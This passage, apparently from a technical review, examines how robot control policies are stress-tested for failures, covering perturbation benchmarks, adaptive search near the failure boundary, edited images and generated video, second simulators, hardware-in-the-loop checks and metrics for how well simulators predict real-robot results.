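If developers train a policy on the list of changes, the list becomes less useful as a test. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs with LIBERO-Plus changes. Its LIBERO-Plus score rose from 67.9% to 79.5% overall, and from 55.6% to 92.8% when the camera was moved. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) then compared the two versions on a different list. Under changes made before the run, the retrained policy succeeded 59.2% of the time and the original 59.3%. The comparison covers only eight tasks, but the improvement did not appear to carry over. Developers should therefore keep some kinds of change out of training entirely, not just some examples of each kind.

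The newer list has 42 changes, 20 of which happen while the robot is working. Across 17 policies, average success ranged from 33.9% to 71.2% for changes made beforehand and from 35.3% to 81.8% for changes during the run. A change during the run can be easier or harder to handle than the same kind of change made beforehand. The policy LingBot-VA succeeded 6.3% of the time when the camera had moved before the start and 60.8% when it moved partway through. When the destination for the object moved, success was 56.7% if it happened beforehand and 29.2% if it happened during the run. A list of only starting conditions would miss cases such as a handler walking into the robot's path halfway through a push.

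Testing changes one at a time can also miss failures that occur when they are combined. Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each pair of changes and found that pairs did more harm than the separate effects would predict. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports a much larger effect. For π0.5, one change left success at 70% and another at 92.5%. If the two acted independently, about 65% of rollouts should succeed with both, but only 12.5% did.

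That result needs checking, however. Five very different policies all scored between 9% and 13% under this pair of changes, and a policy that succeeded at only one of the eight tasks would score 12.5%. The pair may have made the other seven tasks impossible, or nearly so. Until someone rules that out, the smaller effect found by Fei and colleagues is better evidence that testers should try changes in pairs.

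Someone also has to think of the changes to test. In *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning* (Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot questioned a person and a language model about hazards in repeated rounds to improve a robot's plans. In one setting, a team of robots on Mars, the plans stopped improving after about six rounds. This shows only that the participants had run out of useful ideas, and Sheetz and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not solve the problem of "unknown unknowns".

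### Searching near the boundary

A tester learns little from repeating a run under conditions where the robot always succeeds or always fails. An adaptive search therefore does more runs where the outcome is uncertain. Kim applied this idea to a scripted controller that picks up an object and puts it down. The search varies eight factors: friction; the object's mass, centre of mass, size, shape and placement; the number of obstacles; and errors in the arm's joint positions.

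Kim began with 20,000 runs spread evenly over the possible conditions, half on a Franka arm with a two-fingered gripper and half on a UR5e arm with a suction gripper. The program divides the range of each continuous factor, such as mass, into as many slices as there are runs and uses each slice once. The runs therefore cover every factor's full range but only a tiny share of the combinations.

For the Franka arm, the program then divided each continuous range into ten bins and calculated the success rate in each. It kept the part of the range where success lay between 30% and 70%, and ran another 10,000 trials within those limits. Kim assigned 30% of these runs to slippery, heavy objects, because success fell most steeply there. Finally, Kim fitted a statistical model that estimates the risk of failure under any set of conditions. A simpler version, with only friction and mass, puts the boundary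 at

μ* = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

Here m is the object's mass in kilograms, and μ* is the friction at which the arm succeeds half the time. For a 0.1 kg object, μ* is about 0.43. For a 1 kg object, the equation gives 0.82, although Kim's text gives 0.62. An operator who based a safety limit on 0.62 would set it too low.

The evidence that the search beats evenly spread runs is weak. Kim measures the risk model by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk than a randomly chosen success. Guessing would score 0.5. The AUC rose from 0.754 to 0.780 when Kim added the runs near the boundary, but this also doubled the data for the Franka arm. Elsewhere, Kim reports 0.754 for 20,000 evenly spread runs, the same figure as for the first stage alone. The score for a third strategy, searching only near the boundary, is an estimate.

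The search also didn't find more failures. The Franka arm failed 6,668 times in the 10,000 evenly spread runs and 3,615 times in the 10,000 near the boundary. This isn't a flaw, since the method is meant to locate where failure begins, but it may not help a developer whose policy rarely fails. Suppose a robot fails only when the sun's height and the container's angle are each in one particular tenth of their ranges. In evenly spread runs it fails 1% of the time. Within the bad tenth of sun heights it still succeeds 90% of the time, because the container's angle is usually harmless, and the same is true within the bad tenth of container angles. Neither bin's success rate is between 30% and 70%, so Kim's program would not send extra runs there.

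About 100 of every 10,000 evenly spread runs would still fail this way, and a tester could find the cause by looking for clusters among those failures. If no bin for a factor qualifies, Kim's program goes back to using a fixed list, with a range chosen in advance from knowledge of industrial work.

Any search also depends on how failure is defined. Kim counts a run as successful if the object comes to rest within 3 cm of its target, and as a failure if the arm hits anything else. A search at Haneda that scored runs only on whether the push was completed would concentrate on slippery ground and heavy containers, and could miss a patch of glare in which the robot completes every push but passes 20 cm from a handler. Scoring runs by the smallest distance to the handler would steer the search towards that glare, if the tester had included the sun's position as a factor. None of the eight factors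 in Kim's search concerns light or the camera.

### Did the VLAs fail a fair test?

Kim also tested seven VLAs on 68 scenes in the Isaac Sim simulator, including poor light, clutter and transparent objects. None completed any scene, while a scripted controller completed all 68. One of the VLAs, a version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 retrained on LIBERO's Spatial tasks, had succeeded at 97.65% of those tasks. Kim concludes that benchmark scores do not predict whether a policy is ready for industrial use.

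The comparison is not a fair test of perception. The scripted controller calculates the joint angles that bring the gripper to a target, and Kim never says it uses a camera to find that target. If the simulator supplied the object's coordinates, the controller skipped the hardest part of the VLAs' task. The 68 scenes were also easy for the controller, since a scripted controller on the same type of arm succeeded in only a third of the evenly spread runs.

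The VLAs, by contrast, had to work in an unfamiliar setting. Kim says in one passage that the camera and starting conditions were the same in both simulators, but later lists different camera placements, object models and layouts. The retrained GR00T had learned from two cameras, but Kim mentions only one when describing the Isaac Sim setup. Any of these differences might cause a total failure even without a dangerous edge case.

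Twenty of the 68 scenes were ordinary, and the VLAs failed those too. The results therefore cannot show which edge cases are dangerous, since poor light cannot reduce a success rate of zero. A fairer test would retrain a VLA on demonstrations from the same simulated workplace until it handled the ordinary scenes, then introduce the difficult conditions. The scripted controller would also have to find objects through the same cameras. Kim's result does support the narrower conclusion that a high score in one simulator doesn't guarantee any success in another. It isn't direct evidence about hardware, because Kim has not yet tested the predicted failures on a real robot.

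### Editing photographs to forecast failures

Testers may not have a simulator that can render a condition convincingly. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) instead started with photographs from a robot's cameras, taken at the start of ordinary runs. They described a change in words, such as a person standing near the table, and an image-editing model made four versions. A second model, which could read both images and text, picked the best version or rejected them all. They collected 100 edited images for each condition.

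They do not run the robot on these images. They pass each image through the policy and measure how far its internal description lies from those of ordinary images. An image beyond a set threshold counts as an anomaly, and the forecast is

predicted success rate = 1 − share of edited images that are anomalies

The researchers set the threshold so that the forecast success rate matches the actual rate under ordinary conditions. Their two policies normally succeeded about 65% of the time, so about 35% of ordinary images count as anomalies. If 90 of the 100 images with a changed table height were anomalies, the forecast success rate for that condition would be 10%. The method assumes that a policy tends to fail when an image is unfamiliar to it. But a policy may cope with an unfamiliar scene, or misread a scene that looks ordinary in its internal description.

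Majumdar and colleagues checked the forecasts with more than 500 real trials under twelve conditions: three colours of light, three colours of table, four distracting objects, a nearby person and a changed table height. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while the nearby person made little difference. The forecasts correctly ranked the height change as more harmful, though the results were not obvious in advance.

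The forecast success rates were wrong by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The rank correlations, where 1 means a perfect ordering of the conditions, were 0.8 and 0.7. Each real success rate came from only about 20 trials, so it could also be wrong by some 20 points. When the researchers applied the detector to real photographs of the changed conditions, the average errors were 20 and 21 points. They had only about 20 such photographs for each condition, but the result gives no reason to think that better editing alone would make the forecasts much more accurate.

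That is too imprecise to certify a robot, but it can help a developer decide what to test on hardware first. Majumdar and colleagues collected new demonstrations under the three conditions where one policy was forecast to perform worst. Retraining on these demonstrations raised success under those conditions two- to sevenfold.

The paper also acknowledges several errors in the method. The editing model changes the colour of the light without changing the shadows. It edits each camera's image separately, so an added object may have different shapes in the overhead and wrist camera images. A change that doesn't show up in any image, such as a heavier object, has no effect on the forecast. The method also uses only the first image of each run, so it would miss a reflection that appears when the robot is halfway across the apron.

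### Generating the whole rollout

The Veo world simulator also generates the images that follow. For *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team retrained the video model Veo 2 on recordings of robots. The model receives the current view from four cameras and the next poses the policy has chosen for the robot, and generates what the cameras would then see. The policy uses these new images to choose its next movements, and the cycle continues for eight seconds. A person watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

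To test an unusual condition, the team edits the overhead image, and another version of the video model generates matching views for the other three cameras. This addresses the inconsistency between camera views in the earlier method, and the policy's mistakes can now affect what it sees next.

The team compared the simulator with more than 1,600 real trials, using eight versions of a policy and five tasks on a two-armed robot. Under ordinary conditions, the simulator ranked the versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low. A developer could therefore use it to choose between two versions, but not to decide whether either meets a required success rate.

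For unusual conditions, the team recreated the edited scenes with coloured cloths, soft toys and unfamiliar objects. The simulator correctly predicted that distracting toys would harm the best policy's performance least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up most. The correlation between predicted and real success across the four kinds of change was 0.86, but this is weak evidence because four pairs of unrelated numbers would show a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in seven. The comparisons between policies add some support, although all the policies did so poorly with unfamiliar objects that the simulator could hardly distinguish between them.

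The team also found some dangerous behaviour in the simulator. Told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. Told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on a pair of scissors lying on the keyboard. When the team set up both scenes with props, the real robot did the same. These cases show that generated video can reveal real hazards, but the team doesn't report how many predicted hazards failed to appear on the real robot, or how many real hazards didn't appear in the video.

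Generated video can also break the laws of physics. The Gemini Robotics Team shows an object appearing from nowhere while the gripper handles another, and says that contact, particularly with small objects, remains difficult. An invented obstacle could make a sound policy fail. It would be worse if the video showed a firm grip where a real hand would slip, because the policy would pass. Pushing a container depends on contact throughout, and the full job at Haneda would take far longer than eight seconds.

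Veo may be particularly weak for testing adversarial patches, because it compresses and then reconstructs images, which could blur or alter the fine detail a patch needs to work. A policy might then withstand the patch in the video only because Veo had changed the pattern. An ordinary simulator is safer for this test because it keeps the same pattern on the surface in every frame.

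## At which stages can the tests run, and what does each stage check?

Developers can try the same adversarial patch or glare at five stages between measuring the workplace and deploying the robot there. A test can expose a fault only if the test includes the component that causes the fault, so a policy can pass several stages without anyone testing its perception.

| Stage | What the tester varies | What stays fixed | Faults it can expose |
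|---|---|---|---|
| Digital twin | Viewpoint and lighting, compared with real photographs | The workplace | Wrong shapes, colours or reflections in the twin |
| Training simulator | Patches, light, objects, positions | Physics engine, renderer, camera model | Misreadings that occur even in familiar-looking images |
| Second simulator | Physics engine, renderer or camera model | Policy and test cases | Reliance on the first simulator's errors; mistakes in the exported policy |
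| Real computer and sensors, simulated data | Computer, timing, drivers, control software | Simulated scene | Delays, lost frames, wrong data formats, hidden limits on commands |
| Limited physical trials | Real light, lenses, ground and motors | A few scenes, with low speed or a safety strap | Effects that every simulator left out |

Runs become slower and more expensive towards the bottom of the table, so it makes sense to search for failures in simulation and check a selection of them in the later stages.

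### The digital twin and the training simulator

Developers can check a twin for errors before running any policy in it. They can hold back some photographs of the loading area when they build the twin, then place a virtual camera at the same viewpoints and compare the images. Running the same person detector on both images is more useful than measuring their overall similarity, because a twin can reproduce a large grey wall perfectly and still lose the reflective strips on a handler's vest. If the detector finds the handler in the photograph but not in the twin, developers who test there will mistake a fault in the scene for a fault in the policy.

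Patches need a separate check of the twin's colours. The developers can tape a chart of known colours to the real container, photograph it, and compare the photograph with the same chart in the twin. If the twin turns a strong red into brown, a patch search will choose colours that the real camera would see differently. A twin built from photographs may also have the highlights and shadows from the day of the shoot fixed in its surfaces. These don't move when the tester moves the virtual sun, so the twin can be a poor place to test glare even if it looks very realistic.

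The training simulator suits most searches because it is fast and already contains the task. A pass there is weak evidence, though, because the policy learned from images made with the same renderer and idealised camera. A failure is easier to use because the tester can replay it exactly and remove one element at a time until the robot succeeds.

### How robot builders use a second simulator

In *Booster Lab*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) train a walking policy for the Booster T1 humanoid in Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's framework for training robots, with 4,096 simulated copies at once. They then check the policy in two other simulators before running it on hardware. They first replay it in MuJoCo, which calculates forces and contacts independently of the training engine. Finally, they run the exported policy in Webots, with the robot model and software interface used for deployment. If the policy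 fails in either simulator or on the robot, they can change the training motions, the ranges of domain randomisation or the simulator's settings, and retrain.

The MuJoCo replay mainly tests whether the policy relies on quirks of the training physics, while the Webots run also tests the software around the policy. *LocoMuJoCo* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2026), an open-source library for training whole-body movement, includes this second kind of check in its deployment tools. They run the exported policy in a Sim2Sim check and then on the robot, using the same code to assemble sensor readings and send commands. If that code puts two joint readings in the wrong order, the robot should fall in simulation, before the policy runs on hardware.

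Such errors can look like bad physics. *Porting NVIDIA Sonic to the AgiBot X2 Ultra*, by Claude Opus (an AI model), Chekuri and colleagues, describes moving a humanoid control policy from Isaac Lab to MuJoCo, where the robot fell after an average of 2.4 seconds. The team spent weeks adjusting contact and motor settings, but the causes were a difference in the shape of the feet and two errors in the order in which software passed numbers to the policy. With a one-line fix to one of those errors, an already trained version walked for 12.2 seconds on a test motion instead of 2.2. After the team also retrained the policy with matching feet, the robot stayed up for the full 30 seconds of the test.

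Their automatic checks had missed the ordering error because they compared summary values, which stay the same when numbers swap places. A camera policy could have a similar fault if the deployment software swapped the red and blue channels. The average brightness would be unchanged, but a patch optimised for the original colours might lose its effect, and the tester could wrongly conclude that the policy resists it. Comparing a reference image pixel by pixel at the point where it enters the policy would reveal the swap.

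Claude Opus and colleagues found the problem with the feet by adding MuJoCo's features to the training simulator one at a time. The most heavily trained version fell in two-thirds of the test motions when it had MuJoCo's feet, which are made of small spheres. Changing the joint friction or the motor control caused no falls. Testers could use the same method for perception. If a robot fails to detect a handler only in the second simulator, they can add that simulator's shadows to the first one, then its lens distortion, and so on until the failure appears.

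### Testing in both directions

A policy may do worse in a second simulator because that simulator is harder. Jia, Cao and colleagues (2026) address this in *UniLab* by training one policy in each of two simulators and running both policies in both. The simulators are MotrixSim and MuJoCoUni, a version of MuJoCo that runs many robots at once. They run each combination of policy and simulator 100 times on a simulated Unitree G1.

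In three of the four tasks (walking on flat ground, a dance and a flip off a wall), every run succeeded in both simulators. In the fourth, a shuttle run, the success rate of the policy trained in MotrixSim fell from 100% to 92% when it moved to MuJoCoUni. The success rate of the policy trained in MuJoCoUni fell from 97% to 91% when it moved to MotrixSim. These drops suggest that each policy had learned something specific to the simulator it trained in, although chance could explain the second drop.

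The success rates also don't reflect some changes, because a run counts as a success as long as it does not end early. In the wall flip, the average joint position error rose from about 4.4 cm to about 6 cm when the policies changed simulators, but the success rate stayed at 100%. This is another reason to record a robot's smallest distance to people as well as its success rate.

Testers also have to confirm that both simulators apply the same disturbances. UniLab's software generally skips physical variations that a simulator doesn't support and logs the omission. Someone who doesn't read the log could wrongly conclude that the policy handled a disturbance that was never applied.

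### One setting can matter more than the engine

Some policies lose much more than these did. *From Language to Locomotion* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of a humanoid policy that follows written descriptions of movements. Both succeeded 97% to 98% of the time in Isaac Gym, an older NVIDIA simulator, but only 72% to 74% of the time in MuJoCo. These figures alone can't show whether the engines themselves or the way the researchers configured them caused the drop.

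For a more direct comparison, Lu and Chen (2026), in *∇Mimic*, score how well a simulated G1 imitates recorded human movements, with 1 for a perfect imitation. Moving a policy between their NablaEngine simulator and MuJoCo Warp, a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors, changed its score by at most about 0.01. Turning on self-collision, so that the robot's limbs could no longer pass through each other or its body, lowered the score of another group's policy from 0.87 to 0.75. That policy had trained without self-collision, so nothing in its training had taught it to keep its limbs apart. The shapes used to detect collisions accounted for only about 0.02, and the number of steps the engine takes to solve each contact problem had no measurable effect.

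NablaEngine and MuJoCo Warp implement the same equations, so the small difference between them doesn't show that very different engines would give similar results. The evidence for the self-collision effect doesn't depend on that comparison, because Lu and Chen got the same score of 0.75 when they changed the setting in MuJoCo Warp alone. A developer who moves a policy to a second simulator with self-collision switched off in both would miss the problem. Rendering settings such as shadows, exposure and image resolution deserve the same attention in a perception test.

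### Why passing Sim2Sim says little about perception

The policies in these comparisons don't use a camera. The Booster T1 policy receives the robot body's rotation speed, the direction of gravity, joint positions and speeds, its previous action and a commanded walking speed. Jia and colleagues explicitly exclude vision-dominated tasks from their study. The training variations from Al-Hafez and colleagues include gravity, friction, mass, motor settings and sensor noise, but not lighting or textures. Covering every surface in one of these simulations with adversarial patches would therefore not change how the robot moves.

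A developer can therefore truthfully say that a policy passed Sim2Sim even if the policy was never shown an image. A test that is Sim2Sim only in VicOne's looser sense may include patches and glare but still use only one renderer.

To test perception across simulators, the tester has to show the policy the misleading scene and change how the simulator turns that scene into sensor data. The change might be a different renderer, a camera model with lens flare and automatic exposure, or noise that persists from frame to frame. VLAs use cameras and can score very differently in different simulators, but a comparison that changes everything at once doesn't identify the cause.

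It is better to change the renderer and the physics engine separately. Suppose a robot clips a handler in simulator B but not in simulator A. The tester can keep A's physics and draw the images with B's renderer, copying the positions of the robot and every object from A to B at each step. If the robot clips the handler again, B's images are enough to cause the failure. If it doesn't, the tester can try B's physics with A's renderer. The failure may also occur only with both B's physics and B's renderer, for example when a slipping foot turns the camera towards a reflection that only B's renderer draws.

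Testing in two renderers is particularly useful for patches. Renderers differ in how they shrink a detailed pattern when it is far away, and a search may find a patch that exploits a flaw in one renderer's method. A patch that works in both renderers is less likely to depend on such a flaw, but a patch that works in only one still needs a physical test because the real camera might resemble either.

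### The robot's own computer and sensors

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, real parts of the robot run while a simulator supplies the rest. In the simplest version, the robot's onboard computer receives simulated images and joint readings in the format its real sensors use, and sends its commands back to the simulator. The test therefore includes real delays, which an ordinary simulator can hide by pausing the simulated world until the policy has chosen its next action.

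*Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier, 2026) reports measurements of such delays on a small boat that collects floating bottles. Its onboard computer took an average of 248 milliseconds to turn a camera exposure into a target position, including 180 milliseconds to extract an image with reduced glare. A robot walking at the G1's 2 metres per second would cover half a metre in that time. The boat's software corrects for the delay by recording when the camera took each image and calculating how far the boat has moved since. The correction assumes the target hasn't moved, which is reasonable for a slowly drifting bottle but less so for a baggage handler.

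The computer may also run a different version of the vision model. Batista and colleagues, for example, converted their detector to run efficiently on the boat's graphics processor. Conversion can slightly change a model's outputs, and so can resizing or compressing the input images. A tester who found a patch with the original model should therefore retest it on the converted one, using the robot's own image processing.

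Sending images straight to the computer bypasses the camera. To include it, the tester can show the simulated scene on a screen in front of the lens, so the test also covers the real lens, exposure control and sensor noise. But a screen can't reproduce the brightness of direct sun, and a depth camera will measure the distance to the screen instead of the distances in the simulated scene. Faults involving infrared light or laser pulses need special equipment or a physical scene.

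Real control hardware can reveal other faults. When Claude Opus and colleagues handed control between their policy and the manufacturer's controller, both sent commands to the joints for about 1.6 seconds, and the motors whirred. A safety limit in the team's software was also restricting every wrist joint and some shoulder joints. The log didn't show this because it recorded the policy's commands before the software applied the limit. In a perception test, a limit like that could make a patch look harmless by preventing the robot from carrying out a bad decision. That may be good protection, but the tester needs to know that the limit, not the policy's perception, prevented the failure.

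### Separating perception faults from control faults

If a real robot misses its target, the camera system may have given it the wrong position, or the controller may have steered badly towards the right one. Batista and colleagues tell these causes apart by replacing the camera with simulated perception, first in a simulator and then on the real boat. The software takes a chosen target position, calculates which pixel the camera would see it in, and can add an error to that pixel before converting it back into a position for the controller. This requires no image or detector, so the same targets and kinds of error can be used in the simulator and on the real boat.

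The boat's controller was trained in Isaac Lab, then tested both in a second simulator, Gazebo, and on the water. Each set of tests covered 15 target positions under 14 conditions, for 210 simulated and 210 real trials. A trial succeeded if the boat passed within 15 cm of the target on its first approach. Perception was simulated even in the trials on the water, so differences between the two sets of results come mainly from the boat's movement, its motors and timing.

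The worst results came from training a policy without the limit on how quickly the boat's thrusters can change. The boat's control unit imposes this limit, and going from full reverse to full forward takes up to two seconds. The policy succeeded in 14 of 15 trials in Gazebo, the second simulator, and 11 of 15 on the water. In both places it swung from side to side, with about ten times as much unnecessary turning as the policy trained with the limit showed in normal conditions. Gazebo reproduced the problem only because the researchers had measured the limit on the real boat and added it to the simulator.

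Errors in the target's position did much less harm. Even when the software displaced the target by up to 50 pixels, five times the largest error the researchers saw in practice, all 15 real trials succeeded. This is partly because a pixel error matters less as the boat gets closer. In normal use, the position error was around 1 metre at a range of 6 metres, but under 10 cm within 2 metres. A boat collecting a bottle can correct its course as it approaches, but a robot that has to avoid a handler must choose its path earlier.

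Batista and colleagues conclude that more realistic detection noise would bring diminishing returns. That may be true of the random errors they tested. The software drew a new error for each frame, twice a second, so errors in different directions could partly cancel out. An adversarial patch might shift every detection in the same direction or prevent the target from being detected, and they tested neither case. All 15 trials succeeded, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 18%.

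The researchers then ran the boat as a complete system that searches an area and collects what it finds. With simulated detections of fixed targets, it reached all 20 in four field runs. With its real camera and floating bottles, it collected 35 of 40 on its own. The camera sometimes missed bottles because of sun glare, low contrast or distance, but the researchers attribute the five failures to bottles that drifted out of the search area. The software also kept no record of bottles once they left the camera's view.

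Because the targets had also started to move, the drop from 100% to 87.5% does not isolate the camera's errors. Anchoring the bottles, or making the simulated targets drift, would give a cleaner comparison. Similarly, a tester at an airport should first give the robot the handler's true position, then switch to its cameras while the handler, or a dummy, follows the same path.

### Limited physical trials

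The first physical trials usually need restrictions that also affect the result. Claude Opus and colleagues tested their humanoid attached to an overhead frame and compared three recordings with matching simulations. The joint positions typically differed by about 4 to 7 degrees, but in one walking trial the simulated and real robots ended up facing directions 166 degrees apart. The frame held the real robot's body while the simulated one could turn freely, so the team couldn't tell whether the frame or an error in the simulator's floor contact had caused the difference.

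A frame would interfere with a patch test in the same way. If a patch makes the robot drift towards a handler, the frame may hold it on course and keep the camera pointing in a safe direction. Low speed also makes the test easier to pass. At half a metre per second, a robot moves a quarter as far between camera images as it would at the G1's full speed, so it has more chances to correct a mistake before it gets close to anyone. Once the restrained trials go well, the developers need free-walking trials at working speed, with a dummy in place of the handler and an emergency stop within reach.

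The tester should save the raw camera images, the policy's inputs and commands, and the robot's actual movements. If the robot fails in front of a printed patch, the tester can run the saved images through the policy on another computer to see whether it outputs the same bad command. If it does, the tester can replace the patch in the images with plain cardboard and see whether the command changes. If the policy outputs a safe command from the original images, the tester should next check for late or missing frames and look at what happened to the command after it left the policy.

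## How well does a simulator predict what a real robot will do?

A simulator can predict some aspects of a real robot's performance accurately and others poorly. If a container-pushing policy completes 90% of its simulated rollouts, its developers might expect the real robot at Haneda to complete about 90% too. They might expect only that the policy will beat last month's version, as it did in the simulator. Or they might expect the condition that lowers performance most in simulation, such as low sun, to do the same on the real robot. The Veo simulator, for example, ranked versions of a policy accurately but predicted success rates that were too low.

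Different decisions require different kinds of agreement between simulation and hardware. To judge whether a policy meets a 95% success threshold, developers need an accurate simulated success rate. To choose between two versions of a policy, they need only the correct ranking. To decide which conditions to retrain on, they need the simulated robot to show the same weaknesses as the real one.

### Measuring agreement

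Researchers measure agreement by testing several policies both in the simulator and on the robot, which gives each policy two success rates. The Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely these pairs follow a straight line:

r = Σ(S_i − S̄)(R_i − R̄) / √[Σ(S_i − S̄)² × Σ(R_i − R̄)²]

Here S_i is the simulated success rate of policy i, R_i is its real success rate, and S̄ and R̄ are the averages. A value of 1 means a perfect rising line, and 0 means no linear relationship. The Spearman correlation, ρ, applies the same formula to the policies' ranks. If there are no ties among n policies, and d is the difference between a policy's two ranks, it simplifies to

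ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, point out problems with both. Pearson marks a simulator down if its scores follow a curve, even when the ranking is perfect, and a little noise can change it drastically when the policies perform about equally well. Spearman treats swapping two nearly equal policies as seriously as swapping a good one with a bad one. They therefore introduced the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which weighs each mistake by its real cost:

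V(i, j) = |R_i − R_j| if the simulator puts i and j in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise

MMRV = (1/n) Σ_i max_j V(i, j)

For each policy, the formula takes the costliest mistake involving that policy, then averages over all policies. Lower is better. Here is an example with three policies and two simulators:

| Policy | Real robot | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 60% |
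| B | 70% | 65% | 10% |
| C | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Simulator X ranks A and B in the wrong order, and their real success rates differ by 10 points. The largest violation is 0.10 for A, 0.10 for B and 0 for C, so the MMRV is 0.20 / 3, or about 0.07. Simulator Y ranks B and C in the wrong order, and their real success rates differ by 50 points, so its MMRV is 1.00 / 3, or about 0.33. The Spearman correlation is 0.5 for both simulators because each swaps one pair of neighbours. The Pearson correlation is 0.97 for X and 0.27 for Y.

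None of these metrics measures how close the simulated success rates are to the real ones. A simulator that gave the three policies 40%, 35% and 10%, half their real rates, would get a perfect score on all of them. MMRV values are also hard to compare between studies. If every policy's real success rate lies between 40% and 50%, the MMRV cannot exceed 0.10, even if the simulator ranks the policies in reverse order.

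### SIMPLER

Li and colleagues used these metrics to test SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of two common robot-arm setups. They wanted to know whether a simulator could replace some laboratory tests of policies trained on data from real robots. They aimed to rank the policies correctly and did not expect SIMPLER to reproduce the real success rates.

The researchers first replayed recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the joints until the simulated hand followed the recorded path. They then placed a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and copied real colours onto the objects and the arm. Across six policies on one of the two robots, this method gave an average mean maximum rank violation (MMRV, where lower is better) of 0.056 and an average Pearson correlation of 0.924. A common shortcut, measuring how well a policy predicts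 the actions in recorded demonstrations, did much worse, with an MMRV of 0.375 and a correlation of 0.308.

Three of the six policies were the same model saved at the beginning of training, 15% of the way through and at the end. This made the test easier, because a simulator doesn't need to be very accurate to distinguish a barely trained policy from a finished one.

Making only part of the scene realistic could make the ranking worse. In the drawer tasks, pasting in the real background left the MMRV at 0.087, the same as with no visual matching. Matching the drawer's colours as well raised it to 0.142, and also matching the arm's lowered it to 0.050. With all three matched, simulated and real success rates still differed by 13.6 points on average. Li and colleagues suspect that policies do badly when parts of an image don't fit together. If so, improving a digital twin one object at a time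 could make its predictions worse.

SIMPLER also reproduced some of the policies' weaknesses. New plain table colours lowered success by an average of 4% on the real robot and 2% in simulation, while new patterned tables lowered it by 25% and 24%. In simulation, a policy called Octo-Base was unusually sensitive to the colour of the robot's arm, so the researchers wrapped the real arm in gift paper to test this. Octo-Base was again more sensitive than the comparison policy, RT-1-X. The test was small, but it is persuasive because the simulation result came before the real one.

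A background image pasted into the simulator works only with a fixed camera, and it doesn't reproduce shadows accurately. The view from a humanoid's head changes with every step, so simulating it would require a full 3D scene.

### Three simulators and five policies

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares SIMPLER with two other simulators, VLA-Arena and REALM. The researchers matched nine tabletop tasks as closely as they could between the simulators and a real robot arm. They tested five VLAs: π0, π0-FAST, π0.5 and two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T, N1.6 and N1.7. They changed the scene's appearance (blur, contrast and lighting), the positions of objects, the wording of the instruction, or the object to handle. They ran 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real rollouts in total.

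The table shows how well each simulator's ranking of the five policies matched the real ranking. The first five columns of figures are Spearman correlations.

| Simulator | Appearance | Positions | Wording | New objects | Average | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.575 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | – | 0.40 | 0.128 |

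SIMPLER has no test with new objects, so its average covers only three kinds of change. Over those three, REALM averages 0.70 and VLA-Arena 0.60, so the ranking stays the same.

The averages would mislead a developer testing perception. VLA-Arena came second overall and reproduced the real ranking exactly when the wording changed, but its correlation for visual changes was zero. On the real robot, GR00T N1.7 performed best under visual changes and π0-FAST worst, but VLA-Arena ranked them fourth and second. SIMPLER had the highest correlation for visual changes, but its MMRV there was 0.102, compared with 0.046 for REALM, so its ranking errors were more serious.

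The researchers attribute these differences mainly to how realistic the simulators are. To check whether mismatched objects could explain them instead, they replaced the banana in one REALM task with corn, a zucchini, a hot dog, a carrot and a cucumber. The success rates changed, but the ranking of the policies didn't. This is useful evidence, but it covers only one task and doesn't show which part of a simulator matters, because the three simulators have different physics engines, renderers and object models. The researchers also added missing tests to some simulators and changed REALM's position test to make the target object move, so the scores don't describe the simulators as originally released.

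### How much five real rollouts can show

The researchers ran each policy five times on the real robot for each task and kind of change, compared with 20 times in simulation. With five trials, a policy that succeeds half the time on average has a three-in-eight chance of scoring either 20% or less, or 80% or more. Combining the nine tasks gives 45 real rollouts per policy for each kind of change, but chance can still move the success rate by about 15 percentage points either way. If the researchers repeated the real trials, the ranking they use to judge the simulators might change.

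A ranking of five policies is also a coarse measure. There are only 120 possible orders, and a random one would correlate with the real ranking at 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time. The average over four kinds of change is steadier, but all four use the same five policies, which come from just two families.

The zero for VLA-Arena is therefore uncertain too. But its MMRV for visual changes was 0.188, which means the policies' worst misrankings averaged about 19 points. Swaps between nearly equal policies would not produce a figure that high.

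### Whether the weaknesses match

The same study measures how sensitive each policy is to each kind of change. If S_d is a policy's success rate under change d, and S_best and S_worst are its highest and lowest rates across the kinds of change, then

sensitivity = (S_best − S_d) / (S_best − S_worst)

The change that harms the policy least scores 0, and the one that harms it most scores 1. These are the averages over the five policies:

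| | Appearance | Positions | Wording | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | – |

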